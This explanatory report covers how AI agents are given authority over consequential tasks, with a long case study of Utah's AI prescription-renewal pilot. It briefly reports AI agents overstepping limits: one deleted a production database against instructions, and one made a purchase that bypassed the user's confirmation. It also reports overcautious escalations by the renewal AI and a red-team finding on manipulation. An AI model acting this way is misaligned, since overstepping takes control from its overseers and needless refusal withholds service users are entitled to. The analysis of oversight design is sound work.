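# How AI agents are granted authority over consequential tasks, and how fast

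## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machinery. For example, an agent might log in to a bank and file a billing dispute, rather than only explain how to do it. An agent's authority is the set of actions affecting the world that it may take without a person deciding each one. The gatekeeper, who grants this authority, may be a regulator, a legislature, an employer, a customer, a bank, an insurer or the company that built the agent.

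Refilling a prescription, which Utah has let an AI system do, is a convenient example because the task is small and ends in one clear act. When a patient asks for three more months of a drug, someone has to read the record, confirm that the drug and dose still fit, and send an order to the pharmacy. An agent can draft the order for the doctor to correct and send. With prior approval, the agent prepares the order and sends it after the doctor accepts it. With later review, the agent sends the order immediately, and a doctor checks all such orders, or a sample, the following week.

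The order might be identical in each case, but the agent has authority over sending it only when review comes later. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an action to include the operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, so an institution can allow drafting a message but forbid sending the same message.

Authority is different from permission, which is the technical access (a password, a token, an account right) that makes an action possible. Under prior approval, the agent may well hold the login that sends orders, and only an instruction keeps it from sending one early. Instructions can fail, and the agent then acts with permission but without authority. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding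 it, and a purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent that bypassed the user's confirmation.

Capability, meaning what the agent can do well, is separate from both access and authority. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that capability and access together do not justify a grant of authority, because the evidence behind the grant can lapse. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. When a severe disruption arrives, the tests no longer apply, although the model, the tools and the credentials have not changed. On this view, the agent's authority should shrink to smaller positions, or to recommendations only, until somebody has fresh evidence. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), which draws on workshops and interviews with organisations deploying agents, reports that these organisations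 understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides the most convenient vocabulary for the middle ground between drafting and acting alone. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

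| Level | User's role | The refill at this level | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The doctor does the refill and calls on the agent for a summary or a suggestion | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent compares drug lists while the doctor checks the dose | Can edit the plan or take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the refill and asks for the doctor's judgement on the way | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over directly |
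| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops for sign-off, or when it is stuck | Accepts or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sends the order and the doctor can read the log | An emergency off-switch |

Prior approval corresponds to level 4. Later review falls between levels 4 and 5, because a doctor who can still cancel last week's orders can do more than switch the agent off.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow job. That seems right, and it means that better models do not by themselves force anyone to hand over more authority. But the essay's levels of autonomy measure only how involved a person is, and leave out what is at stake. The essay gives the example of an agent that runs all day without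 supervision but can only call a calculator. This agent has a great deal of autonomy but is no cause for concern.

A known weakness of Level 4 is that people who approve many requests stop reading them. The essay leaves open how to prevent this "rubber stamping" and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

### Severity, reversibility and the delegation envelope

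The calculator and the pharmacy order differ in how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that are relevant to delegating it, including complexity, cost, duration and how easily someone can verify the result. The wider literature on delegation gives the most weight to severity, which the paper calls criticality, and reversibility. The paper's examples of irreversible acts are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email. Drafting the email and flagging the database entry are reversible.

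Later review works as a safeguard only if the action can still be reversed. A pharmacy can cancel a wrong refill until the patient collects it, so a check within the hour prevents harm, while a check the following week may only establish that harm occurred. How much a missed error matters also depends on its severity. If an agent sends a thousand appointment reminders to the wrong patients, the mistake can't be undone, but it is mostly embarrassing.

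Designers use the two properties to decide which actions a person should review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks actions on a list of dangerous ones, then allows those on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This is meant to prevent "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides actions similarly, but also keeps human review for actions that are novel or in which the agent has low confidence.

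*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes an imagined hospital agent that helps prepare patients for discharge. It may read charts and compare medication lists by itself, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to accept, but it may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order. A hospital chooses where to put that last boundary. A refill agent with authority to send orders does something close to what the imagined agent is prohibited from doing.

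Armesto and Kolb call the general form of such arrangements a delegation envelope, meaning a range of actions that the institution authorises in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either stops or hands the case to a person (escalation). Their example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may place a hold on a new fare and draft a notice to the traveller if the trip is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the fare costs at most $200 more. It asks when the increase comes close to that cap. It may not buy a ticket outside these limits or alter an international itinerary without approval.

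For an action to lie inside the envelope, four conditions must hold. The agent must have understood the task correctly, relied on admissible evidence, followed a permitted procedure, and stayed within its institutional role. Since nobody can be certain of all four, Armesto and Kolb add a rule about confidence. An action *a* is inside the envelope only if

Pr(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

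where R(*a*) scores the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. A clinic might accept 95% confidence for a reminder to the patient and demand 99.9% before an order goes to the pharmacy (the numbers are only illustrative). The envelope must also cover sequences. A company may allow a user to draft a payment, and allow the same user to approve payments, and still forbid that user to do both in one workflow.

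This proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no deployed system that tests it. Its weak point is the probability on the left-hand side, because a person or program has to estimate it, and an agent's own estimate may be poor. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Answers that recent models gave with 80% confidence were correct closer to 80% of the time. Discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, had generally improved on a customer-service test but not on a test of open-ended assistant tasks. Discrimination matters most for an envelope, because the agent has to identify the particular refill it should not send. Gatekeepers therefore tend to prefer operating limits that anyone can check, such as a list of drugs, a set of roads or a spending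 cap.

Gatekeepers can set and change these boundaries in four ways. Approval requires a person or public body to decide before the agent acts or is released. Liability lets the agent act but makes someone pay for the harm. Restriction after incidents narrows or withdraws the agent's authority once something has gone wrong. Staged expansion starts with limited authority and adds more in steps, each depending on the results of the previous one.

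### How much evidence it takes to drop prior approval

Suppose an agent has prepared *n* refills, and a checker has gone through every one and found none wrong. Staged expansion raises the question of how high the true failure rate could still be, which can be calculated, at least in simple cases.

If each refill fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* refills in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for medical trials by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact values of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8%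 after 50. Drug-safety specialists use the 3/*n* approximation, called the "rule of 3", to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The gatekeeper then has to know what failure rate is low enough. Dropping prior approval saves something on every task, mostly the reviewer's time. It costs something only when the agent fails and the reviewer would have noticed. So dropping it pays when

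saving per task > failure rate × share of failures a reviewer would catch × loss per failure.

Suppose skipping review saves $10 per order, a reviewer would catch 80% of failures, and each bad order that gets through loses $50,000. Skipping review is then worthwhile only if the failure rate is below 10 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1 in 4,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that takes about 12,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the loss, as repeating the calculation with other losses shows.

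| Loss per failure | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 40 | about 120 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 4,000 | about 12,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 400,000 | about 1.2 million |

A shop can collect the evidence it needs for small refunds in an afternoon. Few pilot programs could ever collect enough evidence for the tasks at the bottom of the table, so a gatekeeper who stops requiring approval for those tasks is relying on something other than a clean record.

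*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for when to review an item. Review is worthwhile only when the probability that the item is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. Because this threshold depends on *L*, tasks with different losses need different confidence thresholds.

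The test is hard to pass even for good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 12,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only about a 37% chance of completing 12,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 19,000 trials.

How well reviewers catch failures affects both the number of trials required and the break-even failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless, and that readers should ask how thorough the detection was. If the clean record comes from the same reviewer who misses a fifth of failures, the $50,000 case requires 15,000 trials instead of 12,000. If reviewers are so tired that they catch only 20% of failures, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and dropping approval looks easier to justify because approval prevents so few failures. A gatekeeper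 could equally conclude that the review needs fixing. Organisations can measure how many failures their reviewers catch by slipping known errors into the approval queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

It is also possible to review only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions, so that harm per action grows as the reviewed share shrinks. In its example, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors did not spread, but when they do, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

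### What breaks the sum

Twelve thousand clean trials are evidence about one agent doing one kind of work. When the developer replaces the model, the count arguably starts again, or at least someone has to show why it should not. Arora and colleagues would require every authority boundary to be tested again after a model upgrade, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that developers must renew whenever an agent's tools or surroundings change. An agent that handles 50 refills a day would need eight months to reach 12,000 trials, and because new models arrive every few months, its model might well be out of date by then.

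The bound also applies only to refills drawn from the same mix of cases as the trials. If the pilot clinic had few patients with kidney disease, even a long record contains little evidence about them. The loss figure can also mislead if rare failures are missing from the record. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $100 each and the hundredth costs $5 million. The average is about $50,000, but a gatekeeper who has seen only a handful of failures will probably estimate it at $100, and the calculation will then appear to justify almost any grant of authority.

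AI agents' failures can also occur together. Doctors make mistakes one at a time, and mostly different ones, but the World Economic Forum points out that many agents in an organisation may run on the same underlying model, so a single flaw can reach all of them at once. If a pharmacy chain sends four million refills a year at a failure rate of 1 in 4,000, it should expect 1,000 failures and $50 million in losses. The break-even calculation comes out the same whether those failures are scattered across the year or happen in one afternoon, though the chain might survive only if they are scattered. Correlation also weakens the evidence from trials, since 12,000 trials that share a few templates are equivalent to far fewer than 12,000 independent ones.

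### Why a high average score does not settle the matter

Developers usually offer a different kind of evidence, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a score can hide. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times.

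On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Under a stricter standard, a model passes a family of four question variants only if it answers each variant correctly on all four tries, sixteen answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the gaps between models widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points under the stricter standard.

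Some of that drop is expected because a model has sixteen chances to fail instead of one. But if failures were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right sixteen times in a row only about 61% of the time. The measured 86% is higher because failures are concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

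A gatekeeper needs different remedies for consistent and intermittent failures. Questions that a model always gets wrong can be placed outside the operating limits, provided that the trials include them. Intermittent failures are harder to exclude because a model can handle a case correctly one day and fail on it the next. A second model may not catch the error. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three variants combined.

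The benchmark is harder than ordinary work, so its failure rate is not an estimate of how often an agent would get refills wrong. It includes only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images, which matter less for an agent that works from text records. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt. That is below the best models, though nobody tested the raters for consistency. The models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, up from 49.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

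Rabanser and colleagues found slower progress on tasks in which agents use tools. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. Their newest models predate the ones that Kelly and colleagues tested, so the gap may have narrowed. Regardless of the trend, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person checks its output before anything happens, but unacceptable if it acts on its own.

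A single-try score of 98% means a failure rate of 1 in 50, which is eighty times too high for the $50,000 refill. Even a perfect score on the same test would not have shown that a model was reliable enough. If a model had answered all 3,264 of its tries correctly, and those tries were independent, the 3/*n* rule would bound its failure rate at about 1 in 1,100, which is still too high for the refill.

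## Utah: an AI system that renews prescriptions

Utah was the first US state to agree to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. State officials and the company signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026 in a Utah Department of Commerce news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which describes Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

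So far, the AI has had less authority in practice than it was granted on paper. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began. In this phase, the AI prepares each renewal order, but a doctor must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy.

### The sandbox law and what the agreement waives

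The legal basis is a regulatory sandbox, a temporary and supervised exemption from rules that would otherwise forbid or hinder a product. The Utah Legislature created it in the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) and put a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign each exemption, which for prescriptions means the head of the Division of Professional Licensing. Under the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the applicant supplies its insurance policy and a demonstration version of the product before the exemption is signed. The Office can red-team the demonstration version, meaning attack it on purpose to find weaknesses.

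The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to use its AI for 12 months to authorise renewals of Utah residents' verified prescriptions. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI for these renewals. It also agreed to treat the AI as meeting some of a telehealth provider's duties, such as documenting the patient's history and symptoms, as long as the AI follows the agreed workflow.

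A less obvious waiver protects doctors. Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Division promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

All other law still applies, including privacy law and an injured patient's right to sue. The state cannot waive federal law, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

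### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient in rural Utah has no refills left on her metformin, a common diabetes drug. She opens Doctronic's web application, where Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the Office. She must be a Utah resident. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to collect extra supplies.

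Next she photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label matches her identity. If it can't, it gives her a technical-support address and stops. Otherwise it queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

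The AI then confirms with her how she takes the drug and for what condition. It asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, whether she has allergies, and whether she has been ill or had the appropriate lab tests. It checks for interactions and contraindications using First Data Bank, a drug database, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

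If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase the recommendation goes to a doctor, and in later phases the order goes straight to her pharmacy. If the case is complicated, or her answers conflict with the record, the AI refers it to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the order and can refer it to Doctronic's doctors.

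Medical Economics (2026) reported that in January 2026 Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients the AI did not clear. The patient's own doctor gets no alert. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it is up to the patient to inform the doctor, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts.

Anyone can check most of the operating limits. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan, and it may renew only drugs on a list of about 190. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same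 memorandum proposes that Doctronic have recent laboratory results before it renews them.

### What the three phases require

The agreement expands the AI's authority in three phases. In phase one, a licensed doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

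The signed agreement required doctors to check the system's decisions for the first 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics reported in January that they would check the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The state has since changed the terms. The Utah Office of AI Policy now says that each medication group moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval. The Office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the agreement counted patients, each of whom may renew several drugs.

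Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. However, the agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals in that phase, and the Office does not list any change to that requirement among its amendments. The 10% figure appears to be the sampling rate for phase three.

By the 3/*n* rule, 250 prescriptions without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. Under the original test, most of those 250 could have been for blood pressure and only a few for blood thinners, so the bound would have meant little for the riskier drugs. Each medication group now needs its own 250. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match them, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list reaches phase two.

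If phase two also passed without a failure, 1,250 cases would bring the bound down to 0.24%, or about 1 in 417. With the previous section's illustrative figures (a $10 saving per order and reviewers who catch 80% of failures), 250 cases without a failure would support dropping prior approval only if a bad renewal costs about $1,000 or less on average. With 1,250 cases, that limit rises to about $5,200. Renewing an allergy spray might meet this condition, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has started to bleed would not.

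The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a passing score. The Office has to approve the move to phase two, so the decision depends on its judgement.

### Five months of results

There was little evidence before launch, and it concerned a different task. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that both of the company's chief executives co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a sore throat is very different from noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, made a similar complaint about limited evidence in a March 2026 article, which Stanford Law School summarised in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

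In May the state published results from the first five months of phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations correct and 31% overly cautious.

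| Out of every 100 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 66 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 4 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 2 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds this correct | 19 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds this overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the cases the first one approved. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That claim has the same problem, because doctors' agreement on disputed cases is a poor guide to their agreement in general.

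All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. If there had been 250, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and neither doctor would have endorsed about five of them. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such renewals would be nearly 6%. The doctors were asking for more information in these cases, so they weren't confirmed errors, and they wouldn't necessarily have hurt anyone. Still, a record that includes them is far from the clean one that the 3/*n* rule assumes.

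The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the metformin patient's kidneys have deteriorated and nobody has told her. Surescripts shows only that she has collected her pills on time, and she reports feeling well, so the AI and the doctor both approve the renewal and the case counts as agreement. This kind of review tests whether the AI draws sensible conclusions from the information it has, but it can't reveal much about what is missing.

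About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, rated the reported disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" and recorded no serious safety incidents. An outside red-team test had found potential vulnerabilities when a user deliberately tries to manipulate the system. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That is some reassurance about ordinary patients. While a doctor approves every order, a successful manipulation still has to get past the doctor, but it would not have to in phase two.

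Mello had objected in March that Utah planned no independent evaluation. The Office has since started one to check the company's data.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs. This could spare patients some of the needless video visits caused by the AI's overcaution, but it could also let through cases that the AI now escalates correctly. If Doctronic loosens the system much, the five-month results will be from a version no longer in use.

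### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In their letter, they objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, in which someone should reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

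The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a doctor still reviewed every refill. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the Office could cancel it whenever it did not meet safety benchmarks, and that the Board's role was advisory.

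That is a good answer about phase one, but it does less to answer the Board's underlying objection, which applies fully only once doctors no longer approve renewals. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this point in a letter of 13 May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

Supporters argue that the alternative to an AI renewal is often no renewal. Doctronic's proposal says that at least part of all but five Utah counties is short of primary care doctors, and the Office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites estimates that patients' failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion.

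Those national figures overstate what the pilot could achieve. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and that friction includes being unable to afford the drug. Many people stop taking medicine because of side effects or forget to take it, and faster renewals will not help them. The Office acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. The state will therefore have to decide whether to move beyond phase one based mostly on safety data.

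The Board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. The Utah Office of AI Policy instead compares it with covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies that renew drugs for strangers, and Utah pharmacists, who are already allowed to dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI that asks eight kinds of questions every time may be more careful than these alternatives.

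The Office saw a limit to this comparison. A pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient in person, while the AI has a text conversation. The pilot also deals only with long-term illness, where missing test results matter most. Mello adds that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and then catch other health problems. The loss of those visits would not appear in any error rate.

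The Board's objections changed the pilot. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office rejected making access to patients' health records compulsory because this would shut out many people without a regular doctor. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline. It also proposed closer checks on certain drugs. For blood thinners, a "yes" to any screening question about bleeding, recent surgery or interacting drugs would send the case to a doctor, and the patient would need a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

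The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills. Doctors on the Board now meet the Office regularly in a joint working group and comment on new proposals before approval. The slides for the Board mention about 40 of these proposals.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah approved other medical pilots before Doctronic's had finished. One allows Legion Health to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Unlike Doctronic's terms, Legion's set numerical thresholds. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the state scored both companies the same way, Doctronic's 91% agreement with first reviewers and its 97% figure would both fall short of the 98% threshold.

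In October 2026 the state also let an AI issue first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne to adults in Utah, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI examines photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from treatments the program has approved in advance, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

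ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. First, a doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a doctor checks the results daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The Office's general description of such pilots has stricter review at the start, with two independent doctors approving each prescription, and lighter review later, with weekly and then monthly checks.

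| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| Doctor approves first | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors check afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | 500 patients, then weekly samples |
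| Agreement required | No figure in the contract | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla's system has the most clinical discretion but faces the lowest bar, probably mostly because its mistakes tend to be less severe. The wrong acne cream usually causes a rash, while a mistaken psychiatric renewal can do serious harm. The state also requires Nolla's system to miss none of its hard stops, such as pregnancy, before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. Even with a perfect record over 100 patients, the system could still miss up to 3% of the cases it should block, and much more if few of those patients should have been blocked.

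Two more pilots had not begun by 8 October. In one, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and in the other, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programs for women. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have also signed on to the state's experiment. Clinicians from both already sit on the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, which reviews proposals.

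*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October expansion also brought in outside evaluators. New applicants will need clinical and technical vetting by third parties that the Office approves. For the pilots that start new treatment, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and stress-test the safeguards. This fixes one of the clearest weaknesses of the Doctronic data, which is that the company supplied both the AI and its examiners.

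Before the acne pilot existed, Mello worried in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use could quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended, though she considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk. Utah went from signing its first refill agreement to approving initial prescriptions in under a year, and no evidence showed that Doctronic had left phase one in that time.

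### Where Doctronic stands, and how Utah could stop it

Doctronic was last confirmed to be in phase one. Its original 12-month term ended in late October 2026, and the Office had said that continuing would require a new decision. The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* amended the sandbox law in 2026, and the Office now says it may grant two extensions. As of early December, it is unclear from the public record whether Doctronic received an extension or whether any medication group has moved to phase two.

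The Office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary licensing rules would then apply again. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Doctronic must file monthly reports on renewals, refusals, agreement rates and complaints, and must report any patient harm it learns of.

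In the newer pilots that start treatment, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. Under Doctronic's original agreement, the Office decides whether to order a pause, and it could take longer to notice a problem if it relies on monthly reports.

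### Who pays when a renewal harms a patient

Under the agreement, Doctronic accepts full responsibility for operating the system and must cover any claims against the Office or the Division that arise from its work. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have.

But Doctronic's own terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would almost always be $200. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The state later told the Board that the terms had changed to clarify liability. The state now prohibits companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming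 liability for medical harm.

They must also carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or set aside their own funds. Doctronic says it has the first policy of this kind. Insurance matters because a right to sue a young company does little good if the company can't pay.

The doctor's role is less clear. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". Utah's answer is to make a licensed doctor the prescriber of record for every order. In phase one, that doctor or a colleague reviews each case. By phase three, at least 90% of renewals could go out under the name of a doctor who never reviews them.

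In the Doctronic agreement, the Division promised not to discipline a named prescriber for relying on the AI. That promise is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but a court would have to decide what a careful doctor should have done about an order that the system sent on its own. Mello says that courts have not settled this, mostly because the question has not been brought before them.

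An injured patient has an obvious defendant in Doctronic, because it built the AI and employs or contracts the doctors. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a hospital bought an agent from an outside developer. The developer could argue that the hospital chose where to use the agent and how closely to supervise it, while the hospital could argue that its staff had no way to detect a flaw in the model. A disclaimer like Doctronic's original one in their contract would shift the loss towards the hospital and its insurer. Utah's ban on broad disclaimers covers companies' terms for patients, so it would not necessarily settle how a hospital and a developer divide the loss.

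## The US Food and Drug Administration: from automated diagnosis to agents that treat

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic's prescription renewals, but not federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and makers usually need its authorisation before selling a device that could seriously hurt someone.

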